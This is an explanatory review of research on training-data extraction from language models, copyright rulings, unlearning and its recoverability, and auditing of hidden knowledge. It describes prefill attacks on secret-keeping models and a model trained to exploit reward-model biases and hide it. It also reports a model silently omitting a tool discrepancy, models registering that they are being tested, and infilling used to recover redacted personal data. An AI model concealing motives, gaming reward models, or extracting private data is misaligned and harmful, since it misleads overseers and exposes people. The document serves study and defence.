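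Their measure gives higher figures than Ahmed and colleagues' recall would, because it counts any match of five or more words and adds up matches over 100 attempts per excerpt. Fine-tuned models reproduced an average of 48.5% of books by other authors, but 76.6% of the matched words were in matches of only five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of at least 50 words, or about 3% of a typical book. The share was much higher for some books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where passages that long from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of the text. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 books.

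### What filters and deduplication change

An output filter compares a model's text with protected works before the user sees it. Google's filter sometimes returned an empty reply that named the book, which lowered some of Gemini's scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They infer that Google keeps copies of the books for comparison, though a filter could instead use short fingerprints of each passage.

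A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so it protects only the service that uses it. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter. A filter that checks for exact matches may also miss a copy with a few changed words. Ahmed and colleagues often sent a model hundreds of requests to continue a book without encountering a filter.

Deduplication acts earlier, by removing repeated text from the training data. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often. The method works best on exact copies. The removal experiments described earlier showed that models can still complete a passage they learned from near-duplicates. For a famous novel, a developer would also have to find the excerpts on other websites, and one remaining copy may be enough for memorization if the model is large or is trained on it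 many times.

### Personal data

A private person's email address usually appears in far fewer documents than a line from *Harry Potter*, so a model is less likely to memorize it. The GPT-2 results showed that rare text can still be extracted. Researchers also know less about how much personal data can be extracted, partly because it is harder to check whether a private address is real than to compare a model's output with a novel anyone can buy.

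The most controlled experiments use fine-tuning, because the researchers choose the data. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Given only the text before each address, Llama-2-7B reproduced 35.9% of the email addresses they looked for. It may have produced some of these without memorizing them, since addresses at one company often follow a pattern based on people's names. The result suggests that companies risk exposing addresses when they fine-tune models on their own emails, but it doesn't measure how often models reveal addresses from pretraining data.

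### Diffusion language models

Wang and Asokan were mainly interested in diffusion language models. These models start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, in any order rather than from left to right, so they can use text on both sides of a gap.

Luo and colleagues found that the number of steps a model takes to fill in masked tokens affects how much memorized text can be extracted. Suppose two tokens of a memorized phone number are masked, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 60%. If it fills in both at once, it gets both right 36% of the time. If it fills in one first, and seeing that token raises the probability of the other to 95%, it gets both right 57% of the time. Luo and colleagues proved that adding steps never reduces the chance of an exact copy, provided that the tokens are filled in the same order, the new steps only subdivide the old ones,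 and more correct context never makes a correct token less likely.

Diffusion models revealed much less personal data than ordinary models in tests where both saw only the preceding text. Wang and Asokan showed that such tests understate the risk. When they masked only the sensitive item and left the text on both sides visible, the diffusion models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal data as they had from the preceding text alone. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B then recovered 40.5% of the email addresses, more than Llama-2-7B had. Llama did better still with a method that also let it use the text after the address, so neither type of model is clearly safer.

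The same weakness affects longer passages. When half of a 100-token passage was visible, diffusion models reproduced the rest up to three times as often if the visible text was at both ends as they did if it was only at the beginning. If a company publishes training documents with the names and addresses blacked out, someone can use the remaining text as a prompt to recover them.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

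In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". If courts disagree and find that a model's weights contain a copy of a book, distributing the model might infringe copyright, even if no user ever sees the text. Cooper and colleagues point out that US damages can reach $150,000 per work and that a court could order a model destroyed.

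Two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week in November 2025. The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court ruled that both the memorization in the models and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the court reasoned that the lyrics the model produced in response to simple questions, such as what the chorus of a song is, were too long and complex to be a coincidence. It therefore treated the lyrics as fixed in the weights and didn't require GEMA to identify which weights held them. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026),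 so the ruling is not final.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this and held that the weights "do not store an infringing copy", as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. She considered them purely the product of patterns learned in training.

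The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had seen the model produce the songs in question, while Smith found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's works. Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that the London case might have gone the other way if there had been evidence that the weights retained copies. The extraction results suggest that a court could reach different conclusions about two books that the same model was trained on.

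Smith later gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the legal question "both novel and important" in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette*. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a model could infringe without memorizing anything. The hearing was due in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

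US courts have yet to decide whether a model contains a copy of what it memorized. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative of everything in its training data. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that courts will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

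The approach fits the Munich case well, since ordinary questions were enough to produce the lyrics. It is harder to apply when extraction takes thousands of attempts or works only after fine-tuning. It could also mean that a better filter changes whether a model contains a copy, even though the weights stay the same. Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy. Cooper and James Grimmelmann had earlier argued for a stricter view, that memorized text in the weights meets the legal definition of a copy. On that view, the text could matter to copyright law even if nobody had a practical way to extract it.

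The EU's highest court may leave the question open for now. The Munich court had expected it to clarify the law in Like Company v Google, a Hungarian case about news articles and the Gemini chatbot. But *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court in November not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that a chatbot may still infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves articles from the web and reuses them in an answer. That text comes from the context window, so the publisher doesn't have to prove what the weights contain.

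## Does unlearning remove information from the weights?

Unlearning changes a model's weights rather than filtering its output, usually through a short extra round of training, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In most tests so far, unlearning has hidden much of the information instead of removing it. A few newer methods make the information harder to recover, as does leaving the data out of training.

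### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

A developer could remove a document's influence for certain by training the model again without it, but doing that for every deletion request would cost far too much. Unlearning methods try to get the same result from the finished model. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, state the goal as

M′(y | x) ≈ M_retain(y | x)

Here M′ is the unlearned model, and M_retain is a model trained on everything except the data to forget (the forget set). The two models should assign about the same probability to any response y to a prompt x.

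This goal concerns only behavior. Two models could respond alike to every prompt in a test even though one of them still has the information in its weights.

The goal also allows a model to infer a forgotten fact from other facts. Suppose a model unlearns that Ana lives in Lisbon but retains the facts that she shares a flat with Ben and that Ben lives in Lisbon. A model never trained on the sentence about where Ana lives could make the same inference, so the unlearning meets the goal but does little for Ana's privacy. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned facts can often be recovered this way, and that unlearning selected supporting facts as well made them much harder to recover.

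### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so each step makes the forget set less likely. Nothing in the method limits how far this goes, and it can ruin the model. A variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on text the model should keep (the retain set).

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. For each text, its loss is

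L = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the model now gives the text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 13.9 and approaches zero as p shrinks, whereas the loss in gradient ascent can fall forever. NPO also pushes less hard as it succeeds. At first its push is as strong as that of gradient ascent. Once every token in a 50-token text has become e times less likely, the push has dropped to about 1.3% of that strength.

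Other methods disrupt the model's activations. The best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that texts from the forget set produce activations close to a random vector at a chosen layer. A second loss term keeps the activations for other texts close to their original values.

Localized methods change only the weights that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. Fang and colleagues' method, KUDA, uses causal tracing to choose MLP layers and changes one matrix in each. It also filters out most of the change that would affect the layer's output for retained text. But causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, as the ROME experiments showed.

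### High scores and changed questions

Researchers often test these methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They fine-tune a model on the whole set, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the researchers can also train a comparison model that has never encountered the ones to be forgotten.

The main score, Forget Quality, compares how strongly the two models prefer correct answers to wrong ones. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so a high score means only that the test found no clear difference. With two authors there are only 40 questions, and the p-value falls below 5% only if the two distributions differ by about 30 percentage points at some value. With 20 authors, a difference of about 10 points is enough. In Kim, Shen and colleagues' *TULIP* (2026), NPO on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.81 for 2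 authors, 0.24 for 10 and 0.00 for 20. Forgetting more authors is harder, but a test with fewer questions is also less likely to detect failure.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a high unlearning score means that the facts can't be recovered. The study, summarized in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), applied NPO, RMU and two related methods to Llama-3.2-3B, and several of them reached a Forget Quality above 0.91. A second model then rewrote the questions in eight styles, such as role play, hypothetical questions and multiple choice, and revised the prompts that failed. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

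The recovery rate was 72.8% to 84.3% after unlearning, compared with 87.5% for the model that had not undergone unlearning. By this measure, the methods barely made the facts harder to recover. Simply translating the questions into seven other languages recovered only 2.95%, perhaps because the model had learned the facts in English.

The exact rates are uncertain because the recovery test covered only 2 of the 200 authors, and people who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. A multiple-choice question also shows the model the correct answer, so even a model never trained on information about the authors would sometimes get credit. That model's recovery rate would be a better baseline than zero.

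### Retraining on some of the facts

Changing the question may not elicit a fact that is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced a stronger test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups that give no clues about each other, retrained the unlearned model on one group, and tested it on the other. If the model recovers facts from the second group, they must still have been in the weights, because the retraining could not have taught them.

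Retraining might also improve the model's answers for some other reason, such as practice with the test format. Deeb and Roger therefore gave the original model the same retraining and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies measured on the second group. For facts that the models had learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% for every method. News reports sometimes give this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the comparison is with the retrained original.

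The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much information is recovered, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 60% on a four-choice test, random guessing scores 25%, which gives a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 53%, which is 80% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the information is still in the weights.

When Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning until the model did much worse on material it was meant to retain, retraining still brought the facts back. The need to preserve the model's other abilities therefore does not explain why the methods failed.

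### Two ways to hide an answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of publicly available models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 four-choice questions. A model that picks the correct letter about 25% of the time seems to have forgotten the subject, because guessing would score the same.

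They also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. This resembles the earlier finding that a model can lose a fact for one type of question and keep it for another. Some correct answers may rank first just because they are better worded, but chance would rank only a quarter of them first.

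Shone and Dunlap found two ways in which the methods lower scores:

- Some methods create a kind of trigger. When the model reads text about cybersecurity, the trigger disrupts its computation. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary test appear to work this way.
- Others block the answer near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO) and a method called TAR leave the model able to form the answer in its middle layers, and later layers then suppress it. Training had made a group of neurons that respond to all text 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with TAR.

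Two experiments support the conclusion that the answers were still in the weights. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again. The restored neurons could have brought back some of the knowledge themselves. But in Shone and Dunlap's companion study, removing a single fact usually required changing 44 to 273 neurons, so a few dozen are unlikely to hold many facts.

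The other experiment avoids this problem because it only removes something from the models' activations. In models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, questions about cybersecurity shifted the activations in one shared direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions for which the models ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a single direction can't supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must have had them already.

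Kim and colleagues' work on TOFU also suggests that models form an answer well before the output. They copied an activation from a model trained on TOFU's fictional authors into one that had not been trained on them. On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens, since many are ordinary words. With the copied activation, it predicted all of them. Its later layers had no information about the fictional authors, so the activation must already have contained the answer. Suppressing an answer in later layers therefore doesn't stop earlier layers from producing it.

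A wrong answer after unlearning doesn't show whether the fact was removed or only hidden. When Shone and Dunlap disabled neurons that helped a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A model that has lost a fact may still answer confidently from the related knowledge that remains.

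### A score for the depth of unlearning

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) measures how much of a fact remains in a model's activations after unlearning. The method needs three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one that was never trained on the forget set.

1. At each layer, replace the original model's activations where it predicts the answer with those of the model that never saw the fact. Call the resulting drop in the answer's average log-probability Δ₁.
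2. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model, and call the drop Δ₂.
3. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁ at each layer, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and average it over the layers, giving more weight to those with a larger Δ₁.

If unlearning had no effect, the original model can still read the answer from the patched activations, so Δ₂ is close to zero and so is the score. If the unlearned model's activations contain no more about the answer than those of a model that never saw it, the score is 1. Suppose Δ₁ is 2 at one layer and 1 at another, while Δ₂ is 0.5 and 1. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is

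(2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.5

The calculation leaves out layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less, because they contain too little about the fact to measure.

To check the score, Lee and colleagues applied it to models trained on different amounts of the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter model trained without 10% of the set scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. The score distinguished 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens and 0.722 for ROUGE, which compares the wording of answers.

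The method requires a model trained without the forget set, which a developer doesn't have when unlearning a fact from pretraining. It also measures activations, not weights. If a trigger scrambles the activations whenever a certain subject comes up, the original model may be unable to decode them, and the score could be high even though the weights still contain the facts. Lee and colleagues found that the score varied with the type of prompt, so a single high score isn't enough to show that a fact is gone.

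### Why rounding the weights can undo unlearning

Many people run models with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that this could restore forgotten text, while rounding to 8 bits did not. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Unlearning changes each weight only slightly, and the gap between the values available at N bits is

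s = max|W| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.08, adjacent quantized values are 0.01 apart at 4 bits and 0.000625 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0306, both values round to 0.03 at 4 bits, which erases the change, but they round to different values at 8 bits.

This explanation is incomplete. A change of 0.0006 is 6% of the 4-bit gap, so about 6% of weights lie close enough to a boundary to cross it. Each of those weights moves by a whole gap, so quantization preserves the average change across millions of weights. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces much of the problem to rounding during unlearning itself.

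Popular unlearning programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are further apart for larger numbers. Around 0.04, neighboring values differ by about 0.00024, so rounding undoes a training step that changes a weight by 0.00001, and repeated steps of that size don't add up. Around 0.001, the spacing is only 0.000008, so the same step has an effect. In two widely used programs, this rounding froze 83% to 95% of the weights. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, where some 4-bit formats have a wide gap between values, so converting the weights to those formats erases the changes.

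Yuan and Yuan then switched to stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small steps add up correctly on average. They tested Llama-2-7B after it had unlearned a set of news articles. With ordinary rounding, the model scored 30.2 for reproducing the articles after conversion to one 4-bit format, compared with 0.09 with stochastic rounding. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the models with stochastic rounding had by then unlearned too aggressively. When the researchers stopped training earlier, conversion to 4 bits still raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding, but by only 2.1 with stochastic rounding.

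Converting the weights to 4 bits restored only the exact wording of the articles. In the longer run with ordinary rounding, the model scored 49.4 on questions about the same articles before conversion and 48.4 after it, so it had already kept much of their content. The result also depends on the 4-bit format, since methods that set a separate scale for each group of 128 weights restored almost none of the text.

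Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, studied Llama-3-8B with unlearning in a LoRA adapter. They simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter and measured accuracy on TOFU:

| Method | Forgotten authors, before rounding | Forgotten authors, 4 bits | Other authors, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.521 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.151 | 0.510 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.541 |
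| NPO | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.624 |
| DurableUn-SAF | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

Gradient ascent and GradDiff lost much of their effect after rounding, while NPO hadn't made the model forget even before rounding. Khan and Sohel's own method, DurableUn-SAF, kept accuracy low after rounding, but it also made the model forget almost everything about the authors it was supposed to remember.

The simulated 8-bit rounding probably damaged the model, since accuracy on the forgotten authors was then zero even for NPO, which had forgotten nothing. The researchers describe this rounding as harmless because accuracy was zero for every method. When they merged the adapter into the model and converted the result to a real 4-bit format, the forgotten answers didn't return. Whether 4-bit rounding undoes unlearning depends on the format, the unlearning method and the way the training program stores its weights,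 so a developer has to test the exact version that people will use.

### Methods that hold up better

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tended either to leave knowledge recoverable or to badly damage the model. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer an explanation for both failures. They identified the directions along which activations vary most when a model reads the forget set. For texts about biological hazards, the strongest directions represented common words and broad topics such as viruses. The 50 strongest also accounted for 36% of the variation in activations on harmless text.

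The usual unlearning methods concentrated their changes in these shared directions, and so did fine-tuning that restored the knowledge. In both cases, the top 50 of the directions the researchers analyzed received 33% to 41% of the change. Changes in these directions harm other abilities, and further training on the same subject easily reverses them.

RepSelect weakens the strongest directions before it updates the weights. Of the 512 directions it adjusts, one that is ten times as strong as the weakest is reduced to a tenth of its original size in the update. Only about 6% of the resulting change falls in the 50 strongest directions.

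Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of material, including cybersecurity, facts about real people, and sycophancy. They stopped every method at the same level of disruption to ordinary text, then retrained the models on related examples and tested them on separate ones. RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative did. It withstood prompts with worked examples almost perfectly, and retraining designed to defeat it worked no better than ordinary retraining. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1–2% of the original.

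This is better evidence than a good TOFU score, partly because the models had learned the material in pretraining. Sondej and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger's warning that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is. But a large multiple can still mean a small drop. If another method lowers the probability of an answer from 50% to 49%, a drop four times as large leaves it at 46%.

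Kim and colleagues' method, TULIP, uses the logit lens to find the layer where each answer has formed and changes the model up to that layer. On the 20-author version of TOFU, it reached a Forget Quality of 0.72 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the best other method reached 0.16. Kim and colleagues report that it also withstood rephrased questions and quantization. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, it scored only 0.16, lower than one of the other methods.

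### Leaving the data out of training

Some developers filter the training data instead of relying on unlearning, so that the model never learns the unwanted information. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained classifiers to find documents with hazardous content and removed them before pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced the unwanted abilities as much as document filtering did and harmed useful ones less.

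The effect of token filtering grew with the scale of training. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model did about as well on the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtered models were also ten times more robust to fine-tuning meant to restore the ability than models treated with a leading unlearning method. This fits the retraining results, since fine-tuning can quickly uncover knowledge that unlearning has hidden, but a filtered model has to learn most of it from new data.

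Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a deletion request that arrives afterward. It also gives every user the same restricted model, including those with good reason to need the knowledge, such as security researchers. Anthropic has described a possible compromise called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds groups of neurons to every layer, one group for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about a sensitive subject, only the matching group changes, and the developer can later remove that group. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its production models.

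Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its context window. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous facts that appeared in the prompt. A model with web search can therefore look up some of what its developers kept out of its weights, so the developers also have to control what its tools return.

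## Can an auditor read what a model knows but does not say?

An auditor who checks a new model for hidden knowledge or motives usually doesn't know what to test for, unlike a developer who has tried to make a model unlearn a particular fact. To find out which methods could help, researchers have trained models to keep a secret and measured how often an auditor discovers it. In some of these tests, a well-chosen prompt is enough to reveal the secret. Newer tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language have found secrets that earlier ways of reading activations mostly missed, but many details in their descriptions are wrong.

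### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information without revealing it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appears nowhere in its training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints in 300 training conversations.
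- The User Gender model gives advice that fits a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.
- The side-constraint model receives an extra instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it.

The auditor was a smaller language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, showed it one exchange with the secret-keeping model and had it guess the secret. They then gave it the results of various methods and measured how much its guesses improved.

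Some methods read activations. One was the logit lens. Another was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a long learned list. To choose which features to show the auditor, the researchers scored each one:

score = average strength at the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of all tokens where the feature is active)

A feature active on one token in 1,000 gets a factor of 6.9, and one active on half of all tokens gets 0.69. At equal strength, the rare feature scores ten times as high.

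Other methods needed only the model's output. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead, on the theory that training for secrecy mainly affects the assistant's side of the conversation.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, these two attacks scored over 90% on the user's gender and on the side constraint. (For the side constraint, the score is GPT-4's rating of how close the best of five guesses came.) The activation-reading methods scored lower than the two attacks but higher than guessing from the reply alone. A model can refuse to answer without computing the secret, in which case its activations contain little information about it.

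Almost no method worked on the Taboo models when the auditor asked for the secret word directly. Training had strongly suppressed the word in English, and prefill attacks did notably better when the auditor asked for it in another language.

On ordinary questions, the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original model, before the secret training, either didn't help the auditor or were misleading. The one exception was the side constraint, because the original model could already decode some Base64. So the useful information came mostly from what the training had added.

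The success of prefill attacks may not carry over to real audits. Each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, and a more thorough training process might hide it better. An auditor who doesn't know that a secret concerns the user's gender wouldn't know what to prefill.

The test can also be too easy. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on data related to the secret. This biased the Taboo models' activations so strongly toward the secret that reading it was unrealistically easy. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

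### Activation oracles

Token lists and features still need interpretation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. An oracle learns from three tasks:

- It answers questions about a system prompt it can't see, such as what tone the assistant has to use, from activations in the conversation.
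- It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive.
- It predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the stretch of text behind the activations. Any text can supply examples for this task, because it needs no labels.

The question to the oracle contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder:

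h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 40, v shrinks to length 10 before it is added to h, so activations from any layer have a suitable scale when added.

The oracles trained on about a million examples, all with activations from the original models rather than from models with secrets. Karvonen and colleagues then gave the secret-keeping models prompts that asked for the secret, passed the activations to an oracle and asked it one question. Across 20 Taboo models, each with its own secret word, the oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method. On the side constraint, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracle also matched or beat the best output-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

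The oracle still missed the Taboo word about four times in five. It did better when given the activation of a single well-chosen token instead of the whole sequence, but in a real audit nobody knows beforehand which token to choose.

### From activation to text and back

Most of an oracle's training depends on questions with known answers, and researchers can't write such questions about things they don't know the model represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works as follows:

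1. Take the activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model.
2. Put h in place of a token's embedding in the prompt of a verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model. The verbalizer writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to a reconstructor, a copy of the target model's lower layers, which outputs an estimate AR(z) of the activation.
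4. Train the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the reconstruction error L as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

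This loss does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and the main training raised that to 60% to 80%.

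### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

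This led them to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched for such data and found it, which is strong evidence that their suspicion was right.

In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that number. They mentioned deception only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. The feature-tracing method that revealed the step from Dallas to Texas supported the first part of this account.

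The audit also looked for signs that the model represented that it was being tested without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports counting 16% of transcripts on a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in them. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

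These percentages are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure how often the model recognizes a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even a false alarm rate of one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss real cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

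The comparisons held up well. The rate rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward a direction for "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each.

### Finding a hidden motive

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd behavior.

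With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had SAEs. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations referred to this as a known bias of reward models.

That is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. NLAs also didn't help it find many more of the individual quirks. When the agent could search the pretraining documents alone, it usually found the invented study by keyword, and the NLA added nothing.

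### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that returns tokens instead of paragraphs. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). This gives each layer its own fixed matrix for identifying the concepts an activation represents, whereas the logit lens uses the same matrix for every layer.

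Some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did, though they present the work as preliminary.

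A fixed matrix can add less unsupported content than a verbalizer because it can't turn a weak signal into a plausible story, but it also can't express much more than a list of words.

### Does the answer come from the activation or the text?

Li and colleagues in 2025 and Jakkli and colleagues in 2026 objected that a verbalizer may restate the prompt or add its own knowledge without reporting anything about the target model's processing. The concern is reasonable because activations can contain enough information to recover a prompt word for word. A verbalizer could recover the gist of a text from them and then comment on it as any model given the text could.

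The results on the secret-keeping models are strong evidence that the oracle does not rely only on the prompt. The Taboo models can all receive the same prompt, so that only their weights differ. An oracle that relied only on the prompt would give the same mix of answers for every model, so across 20 different words it could be right at most 5% of the time on average. The activation oracle was right 21% of the time.

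Karvonen and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned model on the same harmless prompt, which removes most of what the text contributes. An oracle given only the difference could identify that one model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

The hidden-motive test is less clear because the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model. Its weights already contained information about the invented Oxford study, so it could have recalled the study without finding it in the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since the discovery is equally useful either way. But NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases and not the general idea of reward-model bias, which suggests that the verbalizer was using the activation.

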